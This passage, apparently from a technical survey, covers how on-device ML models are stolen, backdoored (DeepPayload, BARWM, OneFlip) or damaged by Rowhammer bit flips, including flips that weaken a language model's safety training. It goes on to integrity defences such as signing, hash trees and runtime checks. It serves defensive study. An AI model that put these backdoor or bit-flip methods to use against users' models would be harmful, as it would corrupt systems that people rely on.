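The thief could also use *THEMIS* to add a second mark and then claim to own the model. The study cites earlier work to argue that overwriting cannot fully remove the original mark, and it proposes restricting the tool to authorised app stores. However, the researchers have published the tool's code. Even if the first mark survives, the thief's copy would contain both marks, and queries alone would not show which came first.

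Dated records would help settle such a dispute. Before releasing the app, the developer could deposit a cryptographic hash of the trigger pictures and expected answers with the store. An original copy of the model that has the developer's mark but not the thief's would be further evidence. Without such records, a thief with white-box access might search for inputs that produce a chosen answer and present them as old triggers.

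A watermark also helps only if the owner finds the copy and can query it. It doesn't stop an attacker from studying the model in private to design deceptive inputs.

### Keeping the valuable part on a server

A developer can keep some of the model's weights on a server. The app might run the first layers on the phone, send their results to a server that runs the remaining layers, and receive the answer. Or the phone could handle routine requests with a small model and send only difficult ones to a better model on the server. In either case, the phone's owner could copy only the part that runs on the phone.

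Attackers could still try to imitate the part of the model kept on the server by collecting its inputs and outputs. If the server held a single linear layer and returned its exact outputs, enough queries would reveal all the layer's weights. The server should therefore hold several layers and return only as much detail as the app needs. It can also check the user's account and limit the number of queries, which an offline model cannot reliably do.

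Running part of the model on a server gives up some of the benefits of keeping it on the device. Tsiatsikas and colleagues point out that health and finance applications often face legal limits on sending sensitive data to outside servers. Sending intermediate results instead of the original picture or text may not solve the problem, because those results can still reveal a lot about the input. Running more layers on the phone may reduce what they reveal, but it also gives a thief more of the model.

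The delay depends on how often the two parts communicate. An image classifier needs one exchange per picture. If the phone sends 100 KB at 10 megabits per second and the network adds 50 milliseconds, the exchange takes about 0.13 seconds plus the server's computing time. A language model split this way needs an exchange for every token, because each new token has to pass through the phone's layers before the server can continue. At 50 milliseconds per exchange, network delays alone would add five seconds to a 100-token answer.

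The feature also stops working when the phone has no connection, unless the developer includes a weaker model for offline use. The developer has to pay for computing on every request and keep the server running for as long as customers use the app.

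## What can an attacker achieve by altering a stored model?

An attacker who alters a model can control some of its answers while the app still seems to work normally. Changing the file is often no harder than copying it, because anyone who can unpack an app can usually swap the model and repackage it. Getting the altered app onto someone else's device is harder. An attacker who can run programs on the victim's computer can instead use Rowhammer to flip bits of the model's weights in memory, without changing the file.

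### Adding a backdoor to a finished model

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to train the model on pictures that contain a trigger and carry the wrong label, but many of the model formats used in apps don't support training. *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) got around this by adding new parts to the model without changing its weights.

The attack converts the model file back into a graph of operators and adds a second path from input to output alongside the original one. The new path contains a trigger detector, a small neural network that looks for an object of the attacker's choice. Neural networks normally have no equivalent of a program's "if" statement, so the attack uses arithmetic to choose between the two answers:

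output = *m* × attacker's answer + (1 − *m*) × model's answer

Here *m* is 1 if the detector finds the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a classifier scores a picture 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and the attacker's fixed answer is 0.01 for "cat" and 0.99 for "dog". The app receives the correct scores unless the picture contains the trigger, in which case it receives the attacker's scores, whatever else the picture shows.

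The attacker needs the model file, a public collection of images and a few photos of the trigger, but not the developer's training data. Li and colleagues trained the detector with five photos of each trigger, which they resized, distorted and pasted into 13,394 public images. In tests on photos from 30 volunteers, the detector found a warning icon on a phone screen in 89.3% of the photos that contained one, but a handwritten letter T in only 58.1%. The paper's headline success rate of 93.5% is the detector's overall accuracy for the icon, which also counts ordinary photos that it correctly ignored. The extra parts added less than 2 milliseconds per picture in five standard image models and lowered their accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points.

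Li and colleagues also ran the attack automatically on 116 Android apps and succeeded with 54 (46.6%). They counted an app as a success if it still ran normally with the altered model, so the figure doesn't measure how reliably the trigger worked. They demonstrated the trigger in three apps. One classified a stop sign as a no-stopping sign, one accepted the wrong person's face, and one that identifies banknotes for blind users read a 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints.

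Of the 62 apps on which the attack failed, 34 resisted repackaging, for example by checking their own signature when they start. The other 28 had model formats or inputs that the tool didn't support. Even if a better tool handled all 28, the attack would work on at most 82 of the 116 apps, or 71%, unless the attacker also found a way past the protections against repackaging.

### A backdoor that is harder to see

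Anyone who compares the altered model with the original can easily spot an extra path, and a person may notice a large handwritten letter in a picture. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* presents BARWM, an attack that avoids both problems. It rebuilds the app's model in a format that supports training, retrains it with the backdoor, and converts it back. The altered model has the same structure as the original and differs only in its weights.

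The trigger is a faint pattern that hides a secret text string in the picture. A separate neural network creates a different pattern for each picture, so defenders can't find the backdoor by looking for a feature that all the triggered pictures share.

This takes more work than DeepPayload. The attacker has to learn what the model's outputs mean, collect suitable pictures for each label, and retrain the model. The researchers extracted 89 models from 38,387 apps. Of these models, 40 classified images, and the researchers understood 11 of those well enough to attack. The table gives the average results on those 11 models for this attack and for two older methods that also retrain the model.

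| Method | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Triggered pictures that got the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 91.22% | Does not apply |
| BadNets (visible white square) | 90.83% | 95.34% |
| Invisible Attack (the same faint noise in every picture) | 90.98% | 95.64% |
| DeepPayload (handwritten T) | 87.90% | 83.88% |
| BARWM | 91.15% | 96.38% |

BARWM's lead over DeepPayload is partly due to the researchers' choice of trigger, the handwritten T, which the original detector had recognised much less reliably than the warning icon. BARWM was only about one percentage point more successful than the two older retraining methods, so its main advantage is that it is harder to notice.

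In a separate test on two larger models, DeepPayload lowered accuracy by more than 35 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points for the same two designs in the original study. DeepPayload's detector may have raised false alarms, perhaps because these models expect pixel values in a different range. The BARWM paper suggests instead that the added parts disrupted the way these models extract features, but that is unlikely because the detector runs beside the original layers and doesn't change them.

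BARWM's trigger is also less practical for attacks through a live camera, because the attacker has to calculate its pattern for each picture, whereas DeepPayload responds to an object that someone can hold up. BARWM suits an attacker who uploads image files. The method for hiding the string was designed to survive printing and photography, but the backdoor was tested on digital images on a server.

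### How does an altered app reach a victim?

Android accepts an update only if the developer who signed the installed app also signed the new version. An attacker doesn't have the developer's key, so Android won't install a repackaged app as an update to the original. The victim has to install it as a new app, most likely from an unofficial store.

Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two other ways to alter a model that isn't kept in the app's package. If the app downloads its model over a poorly protected connection, an attacker on the network could substitute another file. If the app keeps the model in storage shared with other apps, a malicious app could overwrite it, though recent versions of Android make this harder by restricting access to shared storage.

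Someone who can persuade a victim to install a modified app could also add ordinary malicious code to it. Altering the model instead gives the attacker less power but is harder to detect. Li and colleagues submitted their altered apps to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, and none of the programs reported a problem.

The wrong answer that a backdoor produces may also be useful to the attacker. To get past a face check, for example, the attacker could set the model's fixed answer to the numerical description of the owner's face, which they can calculate by running the copied model on a photo of the owner. Anyone holding the trigger would then pass as the owner. But the attacker would need to get the altered app onto the owner's phone and later gain access to that phone, which limits the attack to fairly determined attackers.

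### Changing the code around the model

An attacker can also change the code that prepares a model's input instead of the model itself. *Beyond the Model* (Sang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) did this with apps that use ML Kit, Google's package of ready-made functions such as face detection. Before ML Kit runs a model, it records the picture's height, width and rotation. The researchers replaced these values with false ones.

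The paper's success rate of 81.56% means that the researchers managed to insert their code into 261 of the 320 apps that used ML Kit. Those 261 are about half of the 517 apps with TensorFlow Lite models that they collected. The rate counts insertions of the code, not its effect on each app. The paper shows the effect in two apps, where face detection and a feature that separates a person from the background stopped working after the rotation changed.

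The high success rate still shows how much apps depend on shared code. The attacker has to understand ML Kit but doesn't need to know anything about the individual model. Disguising the app's code didn't prevent the attack, because Sang and colleagues searched for fixed values, which the usual tools leave in place when they rename functions and variables.

Giving every picture the wrong rotation is sabotage rather than a backdoor, and users would soon notice that the feature had stopped working. Changes to how the model's output is processed could be subtler. Sang and colleagues suggest altering the scores the model returns, but didn't test this. An attacker could also swap two entries in the list of labels or raise a threshold such as the 0.85 in Apple's text-message filter. The model file would still be identical to the developer's in all these cases.

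### Model files that can run programs

By altering some model files, an attacker can run commands on the user's device as well as change the model's answers. Python programs often save data with a standard tool called pickle, and PyTorch traditionally saved its models this way. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these can include calls to functions. An attacker can insert calls that run commands with all the permissions of the program that opens the file. The commands run as soon as the program loads the file, even if it never uses the model.

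Weights-only formats such as safetensors avoid this. A safetensors file starts with a list of each weight table's name, number type, shape and position in the file. The rest of the file is numbers, which the loading program copies into memory without having to call any function that the file names. PyTorch has also added a restricted loading mode that rejects most function calls.

The program that reads a safe format can still contain mistakes. In 2024 a security researcher at the software company Databricks reported several in the library that reads GGUF, a common format for running language models on personal computers. To decide how much memory to reserve for a file's descriptive entries, the library multiplied the number of entries given in the file by the size of each entry. It didn't check whether the result was too large for the computer to store as a single number. If it was, the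 result wrapped round to a small value. With a maximum value of 255, 26 entries of 10 bytes would appear to need 4 bytes instead of 260. The library then wrote the entries past the end of the reserved memory, which can let an attacker take control of the program. The library's developers fixed the mistakes, but apps that include an older copy stay vulnerable until the apps' developers update it.

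Pickle files mainly endanger desktop programs written in Python and developers who download a model before converting it for phones. The usual mobile formats don't contain Python instructions, so phone apps are more at risk from a flaw in the program that reads the file.

### What a single flipped bit can do

An attacker who can't change the file may still be able to change the weights after the device loads them. The damage from one flipped bit depends on how the model stores its numbers. A 16-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction, and its value is normally:

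(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction/1024)

| Weight | Stored bits | Bits after the flip | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 as a 16-bit floating-point number | 0 01110 0000000000 | 0 **1**1110 0000000000 | 32,768 |
| +5 as an 8-bit integer | 00000101 | **1**0000101 | −123 |

For 0.5, the exponent is 14 and the fraction is 0. Flipping the exponent's top bit adds 16 to it, so the value rises from 2⁻¹ to 2¹⁵. The same flip multiplies almost any weight smaller than 1 by 65,536. Most weights in a trained model are smaller than 1, so one of these enormous values can outweigh the rest of its layer.

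In a signed 8-bit integer, the top bit counts for −128, so flipping it turns +5 into −123. If 127 stands for a weight of 1.0, the real weight changes from about 0.04 to −0.97. That is a large error for one weight, but the new value is still within the normal range, unlike the floating-point value. Damaging an 8-bit model therefore usually takes several well-chosen flips.

Language models on phones often use even fewer bits per weight, which further limits the effect of flipping a bit in a weight. However, many compressed formats also store a floating-point scale for each group of weights, and flipping a bit in the scale changes the whole group.

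### Choosing which bits to flip

*Bit-Flip Attack* (2019) introduced a search for the few bits that do the most damage. It uses gradients, which show how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. The expected damage from a flip is roughly:

change in error ≈ gradient × change in weight

Suppose the gradient for the weight stored as +5 is −0.02, so the error grows when the weight falls. Flipping the top bit lowers the stored number by 128 and should raise the error by about 2.56. Flipping the last bit turns 5 into 4 and should raise the error by only 0.02. If the gradient were positive, flipping the top bit would reduce the estimated error, so the attacker would not flip it.

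This estimate is crude for such large changes, so the attack also tests the best candidates:

1. It runs the model on a small batch of labelled examples and calculates the gradients.
2. In each layer, it flips the most promising bits, measures the actual error and restores them.
3. It compares the layers and keeps the flip that caused the largest error.
4. It repeats the search on the damaged model until accuracy is low enough.

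If no single flip increases the error, the search tries combinations of two or more, as *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023) explains.

The best-known result is for ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 93 million bits of weights. Flipping 13 selected bits reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The attacker needs the model's weights and structure and some suitable data, all of which may be easy to get for a model that ships in an app.

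The 2019 search assumes that the attacker can flip any bit, which real memory doesn't allow. Rowhammer affects only certain weak cells, and each usually flips in only one direction, either from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. *DeepHammer* (2020) therefore starts with a map of the weak cells in the victim's memory. For each damaging bit, it checks whether any available page of memory has a weak cell in the right position that flips in the right direction. If none does, the search moves on to the next bit. For each bit with a matching page, the attacker then has to get the operating system to put the part of the model containing that bit on that page.

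### Flipping weights on a graphics card

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that Rowhammer could damage models in the memory of a separate graphics card. The researchers found eight bits that flipped on an Nvidia RTX A6000 after testing each of four memory banks for about 30 hours. They found no flips on a laptop card or a server card, as with the later GPUBreach attack.

The researchers tried four of the eight flips on five image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. Two hit the top bit of the exponent and ruined every model. ResNet-50, for example, fell from 80.26% accuracy to 0.08% with one flip and to 0.02% with the other. The remaining two hit the fraction and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

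These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each placing a different weight on the weak cell. An attacker doesn't need that many attempts or a careful search. With one of the two damaging flips, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average. The same method did little harm to models with 32-bit weights, because none of the flips hit the top exponent bit.

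The attacker has to run programs on the same graphics card as the victim, and the card's error correction has to be off. Lin and colleagues assumed a cloud server on which several customers take turns using one card. Their method also relied on a memory manager that immediately gives freed memory to the next program that requests it. The attacker frees a block that contains a weak cell, and the manager then assigns that block to the victim's model.

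An attack that ruins a model's accuracy is easy to notice. OneFlip, described in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025), instead plants a backdoor by flipping a single bit. The attacker looks for a weight in the model's last layer that one flip would raise to between 1 and 2. A weight of 0.75, for example, becomes 1.5 if the lowest bit of its exponent changes from 0 to 1. Weights in this layer are usually much smaller, so the changed weight gives one feature an unusually strong influence on the output, but it has little effect unless that feature is active. The attacker then designs a faint pattern that activates the feature when added to a picture. According to the paper, the model gave pictures with this pattern the attacker's chosen label 99.6% of the time on average, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 0.06%.

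OneFlip needs white-box access, some sample data and a program that runs on the victim's machine. The machine's memory must also have a weak cell that matches one of the suitable weights. Finally, the attacker has to get a picture containing the trigger to the model.

Bit flips can also weaken a language model's safety training, so that it answers requests it would otherwise refuse.

### Attacks on memory with error correction

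Nvidia mainly recommends switching on ECC to prevent these attacks, and this stopped GPUHammer because it flipped only single bits. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this defence with a much stronger form of Rowhammer. Memory chips detect rows that a program accesses unusually often and refresh their neighbours before any bits flip. Earlier attacks on graphics cards hid the rows they were hammering among decoys, but spent as much time on each decoy as on the real targets. GPUThor concentrates on the targets and uses decoys mainly when the chip is likely to be checking for such rows.

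With error correction off, it produced between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation cards. The comparable figure for GPUHammer was 16. At this rate, several flips sometimes fall within the same 16 bytes of data, the unit that Nvidia's ECC appears to protect. The outcome then depends on how many bits flip together:

| Flips within 16 bytes | What the card does | Cases on the A6000 with ECC on |
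|---|---|---|
| One | Repairs the bit, and programs keep running | Not a threat by itself |
| Two | Detects the error, stops all programs and needs a reset | 94 |
| Three | Mistakes them for a single error, changes a fourth bit and carries on | 1 |

These results come from four memory banks, each taking about a day to test. An attacker could therefore crash the card about once an hour, but undetected changes were rare. The researchers could switch on ECC only on the A6000, because the other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that didn't offer the option. One of those, the A5000, would probably do worse, since it had most of the double flips and both triple flips they found with ECC off.

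Lin and colleagues used the errors to gain full control of the host computer, not to alter a model. The triple flip worked even when the computer restricted which parts of main memory the card could access, while double flips worked only without that restriction. The card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects a double flip, which was long enough for the attack to finish.

For a model's owner, this route matters more than a direct attack on the weights. A single undetected error in four banks gives an attacker little choice over which weight to change, but someone who controls the whole computer can rewrite any weight that its ordinary software can reach. ECC is still worth using because it makes the attack slower and easier to notice, but it no longer rules the attack out.

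Like GPUHammer, the attack requires permission to run ordinary programs on the card. It flipped no bits on the newer Nvidia cards the researchers tested, or on cards with other types of memory. On a home computer, a malicious program running under the user's account might be able to overwrite the model file directly, which would be much easier than Rowhammer. Flipping bits makes more sense on a shared server, or where the operating system protects the file.

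### Has anyone done this on a phone?

None of these demonstrations used Rowhammer to alter a model on a phone, but the fault does affect phones. Lin and colleagues cite Drammer, which used it to gain control of mobile devices, and Grand Pwning Unit, which hammered a phone's memory through its built-in graphics processor. Neither attacked a model. They also cite measurements in which bits in one generation of phone memory flipped after as few as 4,800 accesses to a row, compared with at least 12,300 on the A6000. Phone memory is therefore not inherently safer, although the built-in defences differ between chips.

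A malicious app would still have to find suitable weak cells on each victim's phone and get the system to place the right weights there. If it could do that, it might do better to take over the operating system, as Drammer did. It could then change any model outside a TEE as often as it liked, without finding a weak cell for each weight.

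## How can a device check that its model is unaltered?

A signed hash lets a device detect changes to a model file in storage. It doesn't detect changes to the copy in working memory, which a Rowhammer attack can alter after the check, and it doesn't stop a device owner who can remove the check from altering the model.

### From start-up to the model file

Once a phone's start-up checks have verified the operating system, the system verifies each block of its own partition when reading it. A model stored on that partition is as well protected as the operating system itself.

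An app's signature covers every file in its package, including any model. Android verifies this signature when it installs or updates the app, but doesn't usually repeat the check each time the app opens the model. Between these checks, it relies on file permissions to stop other apps from changing the package, but malware with kernel privileges can bypass them. A microcontroller usually holds its program and weights in one image, so a single check at start-up can cover both. The microcontroller survey that Tsiatsikas and colleagues discuss also lists write protection among the practical defences for such chips.

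An app's signature cannot cover a model that the app downloads later. For example, Google updates Gemini Nano separately from Chrome. The browser checks for a new model each time it starts and for new adapters every day, so the model on a computer may be newer than the browser's signature. A signed app can still protect the download by including a public key and using it to verify a separate signature on the model.

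| Model | Does the app's or system's signature cover it? | What has to protect it otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped inside an app | Yes | Does not apply |
| Stored in the verified system partition | Yes | Does not apply |
| Gemini Nano in desktop Chrome | No | A separate check by Chrome |
| Fetched by an Android app from its developer's server | No | Whatever check the developer adds |
| Core ML model that an iPhone app downloads and compiles | No | Whatever check the developer adds |

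Chrome's updater normally verifies a signature on each component it downloads, though Google doesn't mention a signature in its account of how Chrome manages the model. Other programs on a desktop computer may be able to overwrite the file after it is downloaded, so Chrome would also have to check the file each time it loads the model.

### Signing a whole set of files

A signature should cover a model's labels and settings as well as its weights. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign all the files together. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group.

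The signing tool hashes every file in the model's folder, including settings and tokenizers, and lists the hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes this file as an envelope containing the manifest and its signature, wrapped in a bundle that follows the format of Sigstore, an open-source signing project.

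The signer can use a company's certificates, a self-signed certificate or a plain key pair. Sigstore also offers "keyless" signing, in which the signer logs in to an existing account instead of keeping a long-term key. The recipient then specifies which account should have signed the model and which company vouches for that account. Without this check, a backdoored copy signed by an attacker would pass, because anyone can sign a model. The check can't detect a backdoor if the developer signed the model without knowing it was there.

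Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer led the work, with contributors from Red Hat, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a free signing tool. HiddenLayer, a co-developer, reports that two large model collections, Nvidia's NGC catalog and Google's Kaggle, are adopting the standard, but it does not say how many of their models are signed.

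The standard mainly addresses a problem that arises before a model reaches a phone. OpenSSF notes that the team that trains a large model is generally not the team that puts it into a product. The product team can verify the signature when it downloads the model, but it then usually converts and quantizes the weights, which changes every hash. If it wants phones to check the converted files, it must sign them itself. An app could verify the new signature, but the tools that Maruseac and colleagues describe are a command-line program and a Python library, which phone apps don't normally use.

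### Checking a large file block by block

A device that checks a model against a single hash has to read the whole file before it can use any of it. At 2 GB per second, that takes about two seconds for a 4 GiB model. Reading the whole file also removes the benefit of designs such as Apple's 20-billion-weight model, which loads only the blocks of weights that a request needs.

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets the device check each block of the model file separately. The developer divides the file into 4 KiB blocks and hashes each one. The developer then packs these 32-byte hashes into new blocks, 128 to a block, hashes those blocks, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left.

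| What the developer hashes | Number of hashes | Blocks needed to store them |
|---|---|---|
| The model's 4 KiB blocks | 1,048,576 | 8,192 |
| The 8,192 blocks of hashes | 8,192 | 64 |
| The 64 blocks above those | 64 | 1 (half full) |
| The top block | 1 (the root) | None, because the developer signs it separately |

The tree adds 8,257 blocks, or about 32 MiB, which is 0.8% of the model's size.

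If an attacker changes one weight in the stored file, the hash of the block that contains it will no longer match the one in the tree. The next time the device reads that block, the system reports an error instead of passing on the data. The attacker could replace the stored hash as well, but this would change the hash of the block that holds it. The attacker would then have to replace hashes at each level up to the root, which can't be replaced without the developer's private key. Checking one block takes at most four hash calculations, and fewer if the device has recently verified the upper levels.

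Android uses a tree of this kind for its system partition, and Linux offers a similar feature for individual files. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes building the trees in parallel on a graphics processor, so that a computer can verify multi-gigabyte models quickly. It combines this with Intel TDX, a TEE for virtual machines on servers, so the complete design doesn't work on phones. On any device, though, outsiders could confirm that a model is the approved one by comparing root hashes, without seeing any weights.

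### What a check at loading time misses

Some programs hash a model file, then open it again to load the weights. An attacker who replaces the file between the two steps gets an unchecked model into memory. To prevent this, the program can read the file once into private memory, hash that copy and load the weights from it.

Checking a large model is harder because apps often let the operating system read parts of the file as needed. When memory runs short, the system may discard some of those parts and read them again long after the check. A hash tree solves this problem if the system verifies every block on every read from storage. But the device reads most weights from storage once and then uses them many times from DRAM, where neither method detects a flipped bit.

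An attacker can also replace the model with an older version, whose signature is still valid because the developer released it. This could help the attacker get past a scam detector if they know of messages that the older version missed. Chrome uses Gemini Nano to detect scams, and Google regularly releases new versions.

Rollback protection stops an attacker from installing an older model that still has a valid signature. The developer includes a version number in the signed data, and the device stores the highest number it has accepted and refuses any model with a lower one. It must keep this number where the attacker can't reset it, for example in tamper-resistant memory with a counter that can only increase. If a new model is faulty, the developer can re-sign the old weights with a higher number.

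The version number should cover the model and its accompanying files together. In Chrome, every new base model needs a new set of adapters, so a device that checked each file separately might accept adapters made for a different base model. A counter can't help if an attacker blocks updates, because the device can't tell that a newer model exists. A signed expiry date would limit how long the device could keep using the old model, but a device that stays offline would eventually have to stop using its model.

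### Checking the weights while the model runs

Detecting flipped bits in DRAM requires repeated checks, but computing a cryptographic hash of all the weights for every answer would be slow. Researchers have looked for checks that need less computation and catch the changes most likely to do harm.

In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) began by studying which bits an attacker would choose. They ran the gradient-based search for damaging bits 100 times on each of two image classifiers, with ten flips per run. The search chose the top bit of a weight for all 1,000 flips in one model and for 913 of 1,000 in the other.

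Their method therefore concentrates on top bits. It divides the weights of each layer into groups, adds up each group and keeps two bits calculated from the sum *M*:

⌊*M*/256⌋ mod 2 and ⌊*M*/128⌋ mod 2

If a group adds up to 300, the two bits are 1 and 0. Flipping the top bit of a weight of +5 turns it into −123, which lowers the sum to 172 and changes the bits to 0 and 1. Flipping any one top bit changes the sum by 128, so it always changes the second bit. The device repeats the calculation whenever it fetches weights from DRAM and compares the result with values stored in the processor's own memory, which Li and colleagues assume the attacker can't reach.

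Two flips in opposite directions would leave the sum unchanged. To make such pairs hard to arrange, the method uses a secret key to choose which weights to negate in the sum, and each group combines weights from distant parts of the layer. On ResNet-18, the method caught about 96% of flips. In a simulation with 512 weights per group, it slowed the model by 1.83% and needed 5.6 KB of storage. A cyclic redundancy check, a standard error-detecting code, slowed the model by about 10%.

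When a group fails the check, the device sets all its weights to zero. This is a crude repair, but most weights are close to zero anyway. Ten flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.79% to 0.18%, and zeroing brought it back to 60.69% with groups of 512 or 66.33% with groups of 128. (The abstract claims more than 69%, which is higher than any result in the accuracy table.)

An attacker who knows the method can avoid the top bits. On a smaller model, ResNet-20, Li and colleagues found that this takes about 30 flips of the next bit instead of ten flips, and they suggest adding a third check bit to catch them. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) describes an attack that plants backdoors by flipping bits. It argues that this attack could also avoid the top bits, but doesn't test this. It estimates that extending the check to every bit would slow ResNet-20 by about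 40%.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, check all the bits, but only in the layers that an attacker is most likely to target. They rank the layers by how much the model's error would grow if the sign of a weight changed. While the model runs, the device calculates an 8-bit hash of each chosen layer, one byte at a time:

*h*ᵢ = *T*[*h*ᵢ₋₁ XOR *x*ᵢ]

Here *x*ᵢ is the next byte of weights and *T* is a table with the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. Changing a single byte always changes the final hash. Changing several bytes leaves the hash the same with a probability of 1 in 256. The hash is far too short to stop someone who can calculate it, so the device reads the weights in a secret order.

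The method detected all 50 attacks on each of six image classifiers by checking one to five layers. It raised no false alarms and took less than 2 milliseconds per picture on a small embedded computer. It can't repair the model, so the device has to load a fresh copy.

The perfect detection rate applies only to the standard attack. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume the attacker knows which layers the device checks, but their tests didn't include an attacker who avoids those layers. Such an attacker would probably need more flips but would never trigger the alarm.

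Language models have too many weights for some of these methods. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the model the same test input after every prompt. The model produces one token, and the device compares the numbers from the model's final layer with a stored reference. If they differ at all, the device repairs the model before delivering an answer.

Tahmasivand and colleagues flipped 500,000 single bits in each of ten models with 1 billion to 30 billion weights. With a test input of 200 tokens, the method detected 91.1% to 99.8% of the flips. With a one-token input, it detected less than half, because fewer weights noticeably affected the result. The missed flips were mostly in the lowest bits and did not meaningfully affect how well the models predicted text. The method also detected every attempt at two published attacks that flip 5 to 25 bits to weaken a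 model's safety training.

To repair a model, the device first finds the faulty layer, then the rows and columns that contain the altered weights. It calculates the original values from stored results by solving a set of linear equations. This method can restore up to 50 weights per layer and was more than 100 times as fast as reloading the whole model, but the stored results take up 1.9% to 5% as much memory as the model.

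| Method | When it checks | What it caught | Slowdown | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | Whenever the device fetches weights | 9.6 of 10 flips on ResNet-18 | 1.83% on ResNet-18 | Sets the group to zero |
| HASHTAG | During every run | All attacks on six image models | Under 1% | None, reloads the model |
| LM-Fix | After every prompt | 91.1–99.8% of single flips | 1.0–7.7% | Recalculates the weights |

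The published evaluation of LM-Fix doesn't include an attacker who knows the test input. Such an attacker may be able to exploit the table that turns each token into numbers, because the test input uses at most 200 of its entries. In a model that uses this table only for input, the attacker could change an entry the test doesn't use without affecting the result. A secret test input that changes regularly would make this riskier for the attacker. Because the comparison is exact, phones with different chips might need different references.

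Error-correcting codes can repair weights as the device reads them, but they normally need extra storage. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) hides the extra bits in the lowest bits of weights that matter little, and uses them to protect the top bits of the most sensitive layers. A secret key determines which weights belong to the same unit of the code, so an attacker without the key can't easily put more errors into one unit than the code can correct.

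In one test, 500 chosen flips reduced a ResNet-18 model for small pictures to 10.1% accuracy. When neighbouring weights were grouped together, the code couldn't repair 22 of its units. When the grouping was secret, it repaired all of them and accuracy returned to 94.9%. Rahaman and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the code's design. On a language model with half a billion weights, this attacker failed without the key at every level tested, up to 1,300 errors, but could break the code again when given the key.

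The method failed to rescue a ResNet-18 model for larger pictures. It repaired every protected weight, but it protected only 10% of the model and the flips had damaged the rest, so accuracy stayed at 1.5%. Rahaman and colleagues also describe the key as a light protection against piracy, because only someone with the key can repair a damaged copy. This does not protect against a thief who has an undamaged copy.

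### Proving the result to someone else

Malware with kernel privileges could switch off any check that runs as ordinary software, or make it always report success. *AttestLLM* (2025) therefore runs the check from a TEE. After every few tokens, the TEE requests evidence about a few randomly chosen layers of a language model. If the evidence doesn't arrive in time, the TEE stops the app.

Checking a few layers at a time is cheaper than checking all of them, and the protection builds up over time. If each round covers *k* of *L* layers, an attacker who has changed one layer escapes *t* rounds with a probability of:

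(1 − *k*/*L*)ᵗ

If a device checks 4 of a model's 32 layers at random each round, the probability that it misses a single altered layer is about 26% after 10 rounds and 0.5% after 40. However, the attacker may need only one wrong answer from the model and could get it before the device checks that layer.

Remote attestation lets a distant party check whether the model on a device is intact. A company might use it to check its cameras, for example. The company's server sends the device a random number. The device's root of trust hashes the installed software, signs the hash and the random number with a key unique to the device, and sends back the result. The server verifies the signature and compares the hash with a known good value. The random number prevents the device from reusing an old answer.

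*Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) notes that such a statement shows what software is installed, but not what the device computes afterwards. A stronger protocol, proof of execution, ties the evidence to one result. The server specifies which function the device should run and can supply the input. It accepts the result only with valid evidence from the root of trust. On a sensor, the function should also include the code that reads the hardware, since otherwise an attacker could feed false readings to a genuine model.

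Rowhammer is a problem for attestation too, because a bit may flip after the device has hashed its software. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) reports that no earlier work had systematically included the effects of Rowhammer in attestation protocols.

### When the owner wants to change the model

An owner who controls a device's software can defeat any check in an app. They can delete the comparison, replace the expected hash, or substitute their own public key, and then sign the altered app themselves.

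A device's owner can't rewrite a hardware root of trust. If it allows only the manufacturer's operating system to start, and that system runs only unaltered apps, the owner has to break the start-up process before altering the model. The voltage attack on Tesla's computer broke this process. Attestation adds another obstacle because a server can refuse to work with an altered device, but it doesn't protect features that run entirely offline.

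Owners may have good reasons to modify a model, such as removing a filter that blocks legitimate content, testing the model for bias, or replacing one that the manufacturer no longer updates. Protection that stops malware from changing the model can also stop the owner, depending on who holds the keys. Some Android phones let the owner unlock the start-up process and install their own key. The phone can then verify the owner's software, and its attestation shows that the software isn't the manufacturer's. This lets owners control their phones without being able to mislead others about what software they run, although banks and other services may refuse to serve them.

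### What European law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network. Where the manufacturer's risk assessment makes it relevant, Annex I requires products to protect stored data, programs and settings against changes "not authorised by the user" and to report corruption. Weights and thresholds are data or settings, so this duty should apply to them even though the law doesn't mention models. The duty applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. Cars and medical devices covered by their own EU rules are exempt.

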